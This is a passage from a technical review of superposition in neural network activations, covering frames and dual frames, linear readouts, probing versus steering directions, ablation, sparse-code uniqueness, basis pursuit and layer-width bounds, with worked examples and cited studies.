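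A second line of evidence comes from how models improve as they get wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a variant of the toy model in which features have unequal frequencies. If the network represents only the most frequent features, its loss comes from the features it drops and falls with width at a rate that depends on the feature frequencies. If it represents all of them in overlapping directions, the loss comes mainly from squared cross-talk. In a network of width d, squared cross-talk between nearly orthogonal directions is about 1/d, so the loss should fall roughly as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions.

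For language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature whose direction is the corresponding row of the *language-model head*, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these rows roughly followed 1/d, where d is the dimension of the activations. When they fitted the models' loss as C/d^α plus a remainder that does not depend on model size, they found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1.

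The fit is suggestive, but several things limit it:

- Tokens are a convenient stand-in for features. A vocabulary of over fifty thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions guarantees dependent directions in the head, whatever happens in the layers before it.
- Random directions also have squared overlaps of about 1/d, so that scaling alone is weak evidence of a learned arrangement.
- Wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate.
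- Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which loss falls as 1/width because many components do the same job with independent noise, although they think it applies mainly to networks with parameters to spare.

Even a perfect fit between the loss and 1/d would support the claim that features outnumber dimensions without showing how many features there are. Once n is much larger than d, the minimum average squared overlap is about 1/d and barely depends on n, so a loss that follows 1/d is compatible with ten features per dimension or a thousand.

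The two papers also count represented features differently. Liu and colleagues count a toy feature as represented if its direction is longer than 1/2, and by that count heavy weight decay reduces superposition. In the ideal low-rank solution of Prieto and colleagues, 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions would have directions about 0.3 long on average. The length test would miss most of these words, even though a linear readout would recover them.

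### Doubts about the count

The superposition hypothesis was partly an explanation of polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can push several features towards the same neuron early in training, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the mathematical result as a constant fraction of such collisions, even when neurons outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if n features each settled on one of n neurons at random, about 26% of the neurons would carry two or more. The mathematical result comes from simplified models, so it doesn't show that most polysemantic neurons in language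 models arise this way. But it does mean that finding polysemantic neurons is poor evidence that a layer has run out of dimensions.

Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated meanings may instead be responding to a spelling those meanings share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* applied standard polysemanticity scores to inputs with ambiguous words. Among the neurons these scores flagged, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form.

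The more serious doubt is that many sparse labels may summarise a few underlying variables. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so correlations between cities could not shape the geometry. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear readout fitted on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others.

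Suppose a researcher describes the positions on this map with 1,000 features of the form "this city is Seattle". Exactly one feature is active at a time, so the code is as sparse as possible. Each feature has its own direction in the plane, and the activation is exactly the sum h = Wx. The directions overlap, and features outnumber dimensions by 500 to 1. Since no two cities have the same position, some decoder can recover every feature. This description meets every condition in the definition of superposition, even though the two coordinates carry all the information.

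Researchers can distinguish these descriptions by intervening on the network, but not by decoding alone. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the part of each city's vector that encodes the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed that part and kept the rest, it fell to 22%. The network evidently computes with the coordinates, and the thousand city labels are the researcher's way of describing its activations. Nobody has a comparable test for a whole layer of a language model. Some layers probably represent more features than they have dimensions, since token identities alone outnumber the dimensions at the input and output. But any count for a hidden layer depends on which labels we accept as features and how accurately we require the network to store them.

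## If the directions are known, what can linear methods recover?

Even if researchers agreed on the features and knew W exactly, they would still have to work out which coefficients x produced a given activation h. Linear methods estimate each coefficient as a weighted sum of the entries of h. When n exceeds d, they can rebuild every activation perfectly and still get the coefficients wrong.

### One activation, many coefficient vectors

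If Wx = h and Wz = 0, then W(x + z) = h, so adding a null-space vector to one solution gives another. Any two solutions also differ by a null-space vector. For the three directions at 120°, the activation (1/3, 0) has the solutions (1/3, 0, 0) + t(1, 1, 1) for every number t. These include Ivanitskiy and colleagues' examples of dark red (t = 0) and salmon (t = 2/3). All of the solutions reconstruct the activation exactly, so we can't distinguish them by reconstruction error or by measuring h more precisely.

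The activation still determines some combinations of the coefficients. A weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ has the same value for every solution exactly when c is orthogonal to the null space. In the colour example, the weights must sum to zero. The differences x₁ − x₂ = 1/3 and x₂ − x₃ = 0 meet this condition, but x₁ alone does not. We can therefore tell from the activation that the amount of red exceeds the amounts of green and blue by 1/3, but not how much red there is.

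A coefficient xᵢ has the same value in every solution exactly when wᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other directions, because every null-space vector then has a zero in entry i. If we add a fourth direction at right angles to the plane of the first three, h determines the fourth coefficient but not the other three. In a unit-norm tight frame with more directions than dimensions, every direction is a weighted sum of the others, so h determines none of the coefficients.

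### The shortest solution

To choose among the solutions, the standard linear method takes the shortest one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Every coefficient vector is the sum of a part in the null space and a part orthogonal to it, and its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. Solutions for the same h differ only by null-space vectors, so they all have the same orthogonal part. The shortest solution is this orthogonal part alone.

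A vector orthogonal to the null space of W has the form Wᵀy for some y in d-dimensional space. Substituting this for x in Wx = h gives WWᵀy = h. If the directions span the space, WWᵀ has an inverse, so the *minimum-norm* coefficients are

x̂ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹h.

Suppose that only the first of our three features is active, with value 1, so that x = (1, 0, 0) and h = (1, 0). Here WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, and the inner products of h with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying them by 2/3 gives

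x̂ = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3).

The recovered coefficients reconstruct h exactly, because 2/3 w₁ − 1/3 w₂ − 1/3 w₃ = w₁, but they are not the true feature values. The active feature's value is a third too low, and the two absent features have negative values instead of zero. The true coefficients differ from the recovered ones by (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), their null-space part, which has no effect on h.

The true coefficients have squared length 1 and x̂ has squared length 2/3, so the rule selects x̂ because it is shorter. Squaring the coefficients favors several small ones over one large one, whereas a researcher looking for a few active features wants the opposite.

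The distortion grows with n/d. For a unit-norm tight frame of 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the estimate for a single active feature with value 1 would be 1/32. Estimates for the other 24,575 features would have a typical size of about 0.001, but the reconstruction would still be exact.

### Dual frames

Entry i of x̂ is the inner product of h with the vector vᵢ = (WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ. These n vectors are the *canonical dual* of the frame. More generally, a *dual frame* is any set of vectors v₁, …, vₙ such that

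h = ⟨h, v₁⟩w₁ + … + ⟨h, vₙ⟩wₙ

for every h. In matrix form this is WVᵀ = I, where V has the vᵢ as columns and I is the d-by-d identity. The canonical dual is the only one whose coefficients have, for every h, the smallest sum of squares that any dual gives, a known result that *Factor posets of frames and dual frames in finite dimensions* (2014) restates.

A basis has exactly one dual because its W is square and invertible, so Vᵀ = W⁻¹. VᵀW is then also the identity, so each vᵢ has inner product 1 with wᵢ and 0 with every other direction. For the 60° pair u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1/2, √3/2), the dual vectors are v₁ = (1, −1/√3) and v₂ = (0, 2/√3). Their inner products with h = (2, √3) are 1 and 2, the correct coefficients.

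An overcomplete frame has infinitely many duals, as *Sparsity and spectral properties of dual frames* (2012) notes. For the three vectors at 120°, every dual has the form vᵢ = (2/3)wᵢ + a, where a is the same for all three. Changing a adds ⟨h, a⟩ to every coefficient, which moves the coefficient vector along the null space. If a = −(2/3)w₃, then v₃ is zero and the other two vectors are the dual of the basis w₁, w₂. This dual correctly returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) when only the first or only the second feature is active, but when only the third is active, it returns (−1, −1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1).

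No choice of a gets all three cases right. When a single feature is active with value 1, the canonical dual's estimates are all 1/3 too low, so a would need an inner product of 1/3 with each of w₁, w₂ and w₃ to correct them. But the three directions sum to zero, so their inner products with a must also sum to zero. According to *Frames and numerical approximation II* (2018), no dual of an overcomplete frame gives inner products of 1 between matching vectors and 0 between all others, as the dual of a basis does.

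### No linear readout removes all cross-talk

A linear readout need not be a dual frame. Any set of readout vectors gives estimates ⟨vᵢ, h⟩, which Shi and colleagues separate into signal and cross-talk:

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ, summed over j ≠ i.

The n-by-n matrix VᵀW holds all the weights in these sums. If every feature had the correct signal and no cross-talk, VᵀW would be the identity, which has rank n. But the rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor, and W has only d rows, so VᵀW has rank at most d. When n exceeds d, VᵀW therefore cannot be the identity, whatever data or training method produced V. The same result follows from any nonzero vector z in the null space of W, because VᵀWz is zero, while the identity would return z.

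A linear readout may still recover some features without cross-talk, namely those whose directions are not weighted sums of the others. The limit only rules out doing this for all n features at once.

Shi and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the error. They assume that the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, and that h contains no noise. In units of that variance, the expected squared error summed over all features equals the sum of the squared entries of VᵀW − I. This matrix maps every vector z in the null space of W to −z. The null space has at least n − d dimensions, and each contributes at least 1 to the sum, so the total error is at least n − d. The canonical dual reaches this minimum when the columns of W span the space, because its VᵀW removes the null-space part of x and leaves the rest unchanged.

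A *tied* readout uses the feature directions themselves, V = W. If these are unit vectors, its error is the sum of the squared overlaps between different directions. This sum is at least n(n − d)/d, with equality for a tight frame. The table lists the errors for unit-norm tight frames, along with the error from guessing zero for every feature.

| Readout | Total error | 3 directions, 2 dimensions | 24,576 directions, 768 dimensions |
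|---|---|---|---|
| Guess zero | n | 3 | 24,576 |
| Tied, V = W | n(n − d)/d | 1.5 | 761,856 |
| Canonical dual | n − d | 1 | 23,808 |

Once n exceeds 2d, the tied readout does worse than guessing zero. In a tight frame, this is only because its estimates are too large. *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (2016) gives the canonical dual of a tight frame as the frame itself divided by A, so the dual readout equals the tied readout multiplied by d/n, and both rank the features identically. The dual readout has a lower error mostly because it shrinks its estimates towards zero. With 32 directions per dimension, it still explains only 1/32 of the variance in the features.

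These figures understate how well sparse features can be recovered, because they depend only on variances and so are the same whether all the features are active or only a few. Suppose ten features are active in the large frame in the table, each equal to 1 or −1. Their tied readouts are about 1 in size, and typical cross-talk is about 0.11. The squared cross-talk adds up to about 310 over all 24,576 features, while the squared values of the features themselves add up to 10. But setting every readout smaller than 1/2 in size to zero would remove nearly all the cross-talk, because 1/2 is more than four times its typical size. That step is nonlinear, and it works only because few features are active.

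The assumption that features are uncorrelated also matters. A linear readout can be exact for the correlated features in Prieto and colleagues' work, because VᵀW only has to act like the identity on the coefficient vectors that occur.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A researcher can increase a feature's coefficient by adding its feature direction wᵢ to the activation, and measure the coefficient by taking the activation's inner product with a readout vector vᵢ. Even when the features form a basis, wᵢ and vᵢ can point in different directions.

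In the 60° pair, adding u₁ to the activation raises x₁ by 1 and does not change x₂. The reading direction for x₁ is v₁ = (1, −1/√3), whose inner product with the activation is x₁. It is perpendicular to u₂ and 30° away from u₁. Using either vector in place of the other causes errors. The inner product with u₁ gives x₁ + x₂/2, and adding v₁ raises x₁ by 4/3 and lowers x₂ by 2/3. A feature's reading direction also depends on the other features' directions, so if u₂ pointed elsewhere, v₁ would have to change even if u₁ stayed the same.

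A linear probe trained on labelled activations learns a reading direction. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations h is WWᵀ, and the least-squares probe for feature i is (WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, its canonical dual vector. Multiplying the probe by this matrix gives back wᵢ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a general form of this relation, from brain-imaging work by Haufe and co-authors (2014), to explain why the best probe might be a poor steering vector.

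They tested the idea on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each concept they computed m, the difference between the mean activation of texts with the concept and that of texts without it. They also computed C, the covariance of activations within each of the two groups. They then compared the directions

(C + λI)⁻¹m

for a range of positive λ. A small λ gives a direction close to one that separates the groups well, while a large λ gives a direction close to m itself. In the additive model, if a feature is either present with a fixed value or absent, independently of the others, m is a multiple of its writing direction.

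Sadeghi and Becker compared how strongly different directions steered a model while holding the side effect fixed, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. The best probes ranked a random text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The best directions for detecting and steering differed in this way in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

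Reading and writing directions can differ even when the feature directions are linearly independent, so this result is not evidence that the models' directions are dependent. The 60° pair is independent, yet its reading and writing directions differ. The three vectors at 120° are dependent, but their reading and writing directions coincide if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In these examples, the difference comes from an uneven spread of the activations, which need not be caused by having too many features. The experiment also compared directions computed from a formula, and ordinary trained probes might behave somewhat differently.

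Reading and writing directions also transform differently under a change of coordinates. If a second model's activation is Mh for an invertible matrix M, a writing direction w becomes Mw, but a reading direction v must become (M⁻¹)ᵀv to give the same value. Sadeghi and Becker fitted approximate maps between their models and transferred each kind of direction by its own rule. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by their preset thresholds, and some of the loss may come from the fitted maps.

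A sparse autoencoder reads each latent with an encoder direction and writes it with a separate decoder direction. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the matrix of inner products between encoder and decoder directions is asymmetric, unlike the decoder's Gram matrix. Latent 1 can therefore leak into latent 2's readout more than latent 2 leaks into latent 1's. The overlaps between decoder directions are not enough to predict how the encoder will respond to an edit.

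### What steering changes

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding tw₁ raises x₁ by t. In the three-vector example, w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so "raising x₁ by 1" and "lowering both x₂ and x₃ by 1" are equally accurate descriptions of the same change to the activation.

Adding w₁ changes the tied readouts of the three features by 1, −1/2 and −1/2. With a ReLU, adding one feature can reduce the readout of another active feature to zero. If h = w₁, the readouts after the ReLU are (1, 0, 0). Adding 2w₂ gives h = (0, √3), whose inner product with w₁ is zero, so the readout of feature 1 is zero although its coefficient is still 1.

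*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a similar effect in sparse autoencoders. Adding randomly chosen decoder directions to an activation, with positive weights, turned off some latents that had been active. According to the paper, this interference plausibly contributes to the loss of latents when a prompt becomes more specific, but is not enough to explain it.

The frame inequality limits how selective an edit can be. Adding any vector δ changes the tied readouts by ⟨δ, w₁⟩, …, ⟨δ, wₙ⟩, and the squares of these changes sum to between A‖δ‖² and B‖δ‖². In a unit-norm tight frame, the sum is (n/d)‖δ‖². With 32 directions per dimension, adding one feature direction changes its own readout by 1, and the squared changes in the other readouts sum to 31. Each of those other changes is typically only 0.036, so a later layer that filters out small values may not respond to them.

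*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage in nearly the same way, as the expected squared change in the activation's inner products with non-target feature directions. If feature directions are spread evenly, the damage depends only on the length of the edit, but if they cluster, an edit towards a cluster disturbs many features at once. Since nobody can list a model's features, the paper estimates the damage from the second moments of ordinary activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this estimate and accuracy was below −0.9 on six benchmarks. That fits the geometric account, but larger edits of any kind would increase the estimate and could also lower accuracy.

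Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on behaviour more directly. They steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or concision, and had another model score the outputs from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. In 33–50% of the tested pairs of different behaviours, steering towards one significantly changed the score on the other, with a median change of 0.20–0.25 points. Random steering directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

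The low figure for random directions is evidence against the explanation that many tiny overlaps caused the behavioural side effects. In a tight frame, a random vector changes the tied readouts by the same total amount as a feature direction of equal length, so under that explanation random directions should have had sizeable effects too. The side effects Ong and colleagues found were concentrated, with one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explaining about 64% of their variance.

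Overlap between steering vectors also predicted the side effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of their variance, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%. Any such measure gives the same value for the effect of steering A on B as for the effect of steering B on A, but in 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

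Ong and colleagues had more success when they treated writing and reading separately. They used a map fitted on unsteered text to estimate how a steering vector would change activations at a later layer, then read the result with a probe for the other behaviour. This predicted the direction of 68–78% of the side effects they flagged as major. Some of the remaining error probably comes from nonlinear computation between the layers, and a behaviour such as "thoroughness" may involve many features.

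Using more directions at once can increase the interference. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered diffusion language models, which refine the whole text over several steps, towards positive sentiment. Interference was modest with 20 features per direction, but with 50, one model's formality score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, even though the steering was not meant to change formality.

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique feature direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in two models. The average differences in effect were negligible by the paper's threshold. Many different vectors can therefore have similar effects on behaviour, though random additions are a fairly weak test of how different those vectors can be.

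### What ablation removes

Ablation tests whether a model needs a feature by removing it. One method projects out the feature's direction. For a unit vector w₁ this gives

h′ = h − ⟨h, w₁⟩w₁.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a variant that first subtracts the mean activation, which sets the coordinate along w₁ to its average value instead of zero. Both variants preserve everything orthogonal to w₁, but the other features are not orthogonal to it.

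In the three-vector example, projecting out w₁ turns w₂ into (0, √3/2) and w₃ into (0, −√3/2), which cuts the squared length of each from 1 to 3/4. The two directions are now exact opposites, so features 2 and 3 cancel whenever their values are equal. A test meant to remove only feature 1 therefore also weakens the other two and makes them harder to tell apart. In general, projecting out w₁ reduces the squared length of another unit direction wⱼ by ⟨w₁, wⱼ⟩². For 24,576 unit directions in a tight frame of 768 dimensions, each of the others loses about 0.13% of its squared length on average, but their combined loss is 31 times that of w₁.

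The alternative is to subtract only the feature's own contribution, x₁w₁. This leaves the other feature directions intact, but it requires the coefficient x₁, which h does not determine. The table shows what happens to the activation (1/3, 0) under three sets of coefficients that all rebuild it exactly. The last column divides a score, the first entry of h (here 1/3), among the features. Each feature's share is its coefficient times the first entry of its direction.

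| Assumed coefficients | Activation after subtracting x₁w₁ | Shares of the score |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | (−2/3, 0) | 1, −1/3, −1/3 |
| (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), minimum norm | (1/9, 0) | 2/9, 1/18, 1/18 |

Depending on the coefficients, subtracting "feature 1" can leave nothing, reverse the activation and double its length, or leave a third of it. Features 2 and 3 can likewise contribute nothing to the score, lower it or raise it. The shares add up to the correct score in every row, so checking their sum, a common test of an attribution method, does not help to choose between the sets of coefficients.

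The same problem affects attributions based on a sparse autoencoder. Its latents give one set of coefficients, but another dictionary or another rule for choosing the code could assign different shares to the same activation. Comparing these shares with the effects of ablation is useful, but disagreements can have causes unrelated to overlapping directions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared probe weights on individual latents with the effects of setting those latents to zero. In 213 of the 548 cases where ablation had a non-negligible effect, the probe implied no effect because it read only the final token, where the latent was never active.

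## When does sparsity make the coefficients unique?

Many coefficient vectors can rebuild the same activation, so choosing among them requires an assumption about the features. The usual assumption is that few features are active at once. We call a coefficient vector, or *code*, k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. If no two k-sparse codes give the same activation, the activation h determines the k-sparse code x, even though W has a null space.

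### The spark condition

Suppose two different k-sparse codes x and x′ give the same activation. Their difference lies in the null space and has at most 2k nonzero entries, because each code contributes at most k. Those entries are the weights of a dependence among at most 2k directions, so the spark is at most 2k.

The converse also holds. If some group of at most 2k directions is dependent, its weights form a null-space vector z with at most 2k nonzero entries. We can split these entries into two groups of at most k, let x be the first group, and let x′ be the second with its signs reversed. Then x − x′ = z, so Wx = Wx′. All k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when

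spark(W) > 2k.

The condition comes from Donoho and Elad (2003). Since any d + 1 directions are dependent, the spark is at most d + 1, and k can be at most d/2. The 32 randomly rotated bases of 768-dimensional space have the maximum spark, 769, so codes with up to 384 active features are unique among their 24,576 directions. If the 32 bases were copies of one another, the spark would be 2 and even a single active feature would be ambiguous.

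The three directions at 120° have spark 3, so codes whose values can be positive or negative are unique only for k = 1. Uniqueness fails with two active features because w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same activation.

Sparse codes are more often unique if their coefficients can't be negative. The difference between two nonnegative k-sparse codes has at most k positive entries, from the first code, and at most k negative entries, from the second. Nonnegative k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when no nonzero null-space vector has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. For the three directions, every nonzero null-space vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) and has three entries of the same sign, so nonnegative codes are unique for k = 2. We can find the code by taking any solution and subtracting its smallest coefficient from all three. For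 example, the minimum-norm coefficients of the activation (1/3, 0) are (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), and subtracting −1/9 gives (1/3, 0, 0), the dark red in the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

Nonnegativity does not always help. If w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and w₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, the spark is again 3, but the null space contains (1, 1, −√2), which has two positive entries and one negative. Nonnegative codes are then unique only for k = 1.

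A unique code can still be wrong. Every point in the plane has a nonnegative code that uses at most two of the three colours, including the point for salmon, which contains all three. Decoding salmon under the sparsity assumption gives dark red with no reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the activation that the assumption was false.

### What coherence guarantees

Computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, so researchers usually rely on conditions that are easier to work with. The simplest uses the coherence μ, which takes only pairwise inner products to compute. A dependent group of unit vectors has at least 1 + 1/μ members, so the spark is at least that large, and k-sparse codes are unique if

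k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

At a coherence of 0.0355, about the Welch bound for 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the condition allows 14 active features. No set of that many real vectors reaches the bound, and for random directions, whose largest overlap is about 0.21, the condition allows only 2. The randomly rotated bases have similar coherence, yet their codes are unique up to 384 active features. The condition is much stricter than necessary for them because it covers the worst case, where every overlap in a group is as large as the largest one and has the least favourable sign.

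Real dictionaries fall outside the coherence condition. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small, and about 36 latents were active on an average input. The condition could not guarantee unique codes with that many active latents, even if the dictionary's directions were spread out perfectly. The codes may still be unique, but showing this requires another argument.

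Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1. The three directions at 120° satisfy it for k = 2, although their signed two-sparse codes are not unique. The condition ensures that any k directions are linearly independent, so the coefficients are unique once we know which k features are active. It does not ensure that we can determine which features those are.

### Finding the code with basis pursuit

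Even when the sparse code is unique, someone has to find it. There are about 3 × 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 14 directions out of 24,576, so trying them all is hopeless. *Basis pursuit* takes a shortcut. Among all solutions of Wx = h, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values,

|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|.

This is a linear program, which efficient algorithms can solve. Unlike the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values does not favour several small coefficients over one large one. For h = w₁ in the three-direction example, the sum of absolute values is 4/3 for the minimum-norm solution (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). Basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 0), the correct code.

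If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. Basis pursuit now returns (0, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 1 instead of 2. If we allow only nonnegative coefficients, that solution is excluded and basis pursuit returns (1, 1, 0). In this example, basis pursuit therefore succeeds exactly when the code is unique, though in general it can fail on a unique code.

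Basis pursuit recovers every signed k-sparse code if and only if, for every nonzero vector in the null space, the absolute values of any k entries sum to less than those of the remaining entries. This condition is called the *null space property*. To see why it is sufficient, let x be the true code and x + z another solution, with z in the null space. Moving from x to x + z can lower the sum of absolute values only at the active features, and by at most the sum of the absolute values of z there. At the inactive features, the sum rises by the sum of the absolute values of z there. The null space property makes this rise larger than any fall at the active features, so every other solution has a larger sum than x.

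If coherence is low enough, any k entries of a nonzero z with Wz = 0 hold less than half of the total size of its entries. Taking the inner product of Wz = 0 with wᵢ shows that |zᵢ| is at most μ times the total size of the other entries. Each entry is therefore at most a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total, so k entries hold less than half of it when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is the same condition that makes the codes unique, so it also ensures that basis pursuit finds them.

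### Restricted isometry and noise

The spark condition guarantees uniqueness only when the code reproduces the activation exactly. Suppose w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors, where w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and w₃ is w₁ + w₂ rescaled to unit length and tilted out of their plane by 0.05 radians (about 3°). The three directions are independent, so an activation in their span has only one exact code. But √2w₃ and w₁ + w₂ differ by only 5% of their length, so a decoder that tolerates a 5% error can't distinguish one active feature from two.

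The *restricted isometry property* rules out near-dependence as well as dependence. It requires a δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. The inequality resembles the one that defines a frame, but it concerns sparse coefficient vectors instead of activations. It could not hold for all z, because W maps null-space vectors to zero.

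To compare two k-sparse codes, we need the property for vectors with 2k nonzero entries, since their difference can have that many. It then implies that the spark exceeds 2k. If both codes rebuild h to within an error of ε, it also implies that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ),

so a small reconstruction error leaves only a small uncertainty in the coefficients, provided that δ is not close to 1. In the tilted example, δ is at least 0.998 and the bound is useless. For the three directions at 120°, δ is 1/2 for vectors with two nonzero entries and 1 for vectors with three.

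If δ is small enough, basis pursuit also recovers the code and remains stable under noise. O'Neill and colleagues note that many random matrices readily satisfy the property. But checking it directly for a particular dictionary means examining every group of up to 2k directions. Coherence is easy to compute for a real dictionary, but its guarantee covers few active features. Restricted isometry covers many more, but it is practical to establish mainly for random dictionaries.

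### How wide must the layer be?

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. A neural network layer instead applies the same linear map to every input, which is why Elhage and colleagues expected networks to store features linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat storage and access separately and show that access requires a much wider layer than storage does.

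For storage with an unrestricted decoder, the paper restates a classical result from compressed sensing that n directions can be chosen in d dimensions, with d of order k log(n/k), so that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly. The paper's own results are for a fixed linear map V that must estimate every coefficient to within ε, for every k-sparse code with values between −1 and 1. In that case, d of order k² log n is sufficient, and d of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

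The argument for the sufficient width uses random directions, with each direction serving as its own readout. If all overlaps are below ε/k, the cross-talk from k active features is below ε. Random directions have overlaps that small once d is of order (log n)/(ε/k)², so the sufficient width grows as k².

The lower bound is harder to prove because V need not equal W. The matrix VᵀW must have diagonal entries close to 1, but its rank is at most d. A theorem of Alon shows that such a matrix has a large off-diagonal entry if d is too small. Garg and colleagues use this theorem to show that every sufficiently large subset of the features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph can have, then implies that one readout picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so when those k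 features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

The table gives growth rates for n = 24,576, using natural logarithms and omitting constant factors. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing rows, but they are not estimates of the required width.

| Active features k | Basis pursuit, k log(n/k) | One linear map, necessary | One linear map, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 339 | 1,011 |
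| 20 | 142 | 950 | 4,044 |
| 40 | 257 | 2,785 | 16,175 |

Going from 10 to 40 active features roughly triples the width basis pursuit needs and multiplies the width a linear map needs by 8 to 16. The constants also affect the required width. For ε = 1/2, the random construction needs d ≥ 16k² log n, so 768 dimensions are enough for only two active features out of 24,576.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function after the linear map doesn't remove this requirement, at least for features that are either 0 or 1. They prove the same lower bound for a threshold on the linear readout, and such a threshold separates active from inactive cases whenever the nonlinear readout does.

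They also show that linear access does not require low coherence. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, then add a multiple of one shared vector to every writing direction and a multiple of a second shared vector to every reading direction. If each shared part is three times as long as the individual part, any two writing directions, or any two reading directions, have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's own reading and writing directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readout still works because the two shared vectors are almost orthogonal to each other and to the individual parts. The required width still grows like k² log n, though with a larger constant. The coherence of this dictionary would guarantee unique coefficients only when a single feature is active.

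### Every pattern or most patterns

The lower bound applies to a readout that must work for every combination of active features, as Shi and colleagues emphasise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how much changes when the readout has to work only for most combinations. They use the readout from the toy models, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and check only whether its nonzero entries match the active features. They set feature values to 0 or 1 so that no active feature is too weak to detect.

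For unit directions, they find that a b suitable for every pattern of at most k features exists if and only if, for each direction, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps plus the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps is less than 1. The first sum is the highest readout an absent feature can have, and the second is how far an active feature's readout can fall below 1, so the condition guarantees a gap between the two cases where a threshold can sit. Checking it requires only the sorted overlaps of each direction, which makes it far easier than computing the spark.

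In the three-direction example, there are no positive overlaps and every negative one has size 1/2, so the condition holds for k = 2. If features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU returns (1/2, 1/2, 0). These are the right features, but at half their correct values.

For real equiangular tight frames with n above d + 1, the readout always works up to the largest k that the coherence condition allows, which is of order √d, but not for every pattern above it. For random Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee recovery up to order √(d/log n). The paper's illustration uses 50 directions in 25 dimensions with a coherence of 1/7. The worst-case limit is then 3 active features, but the readout correctly identifies the illustrated pattern of 6.

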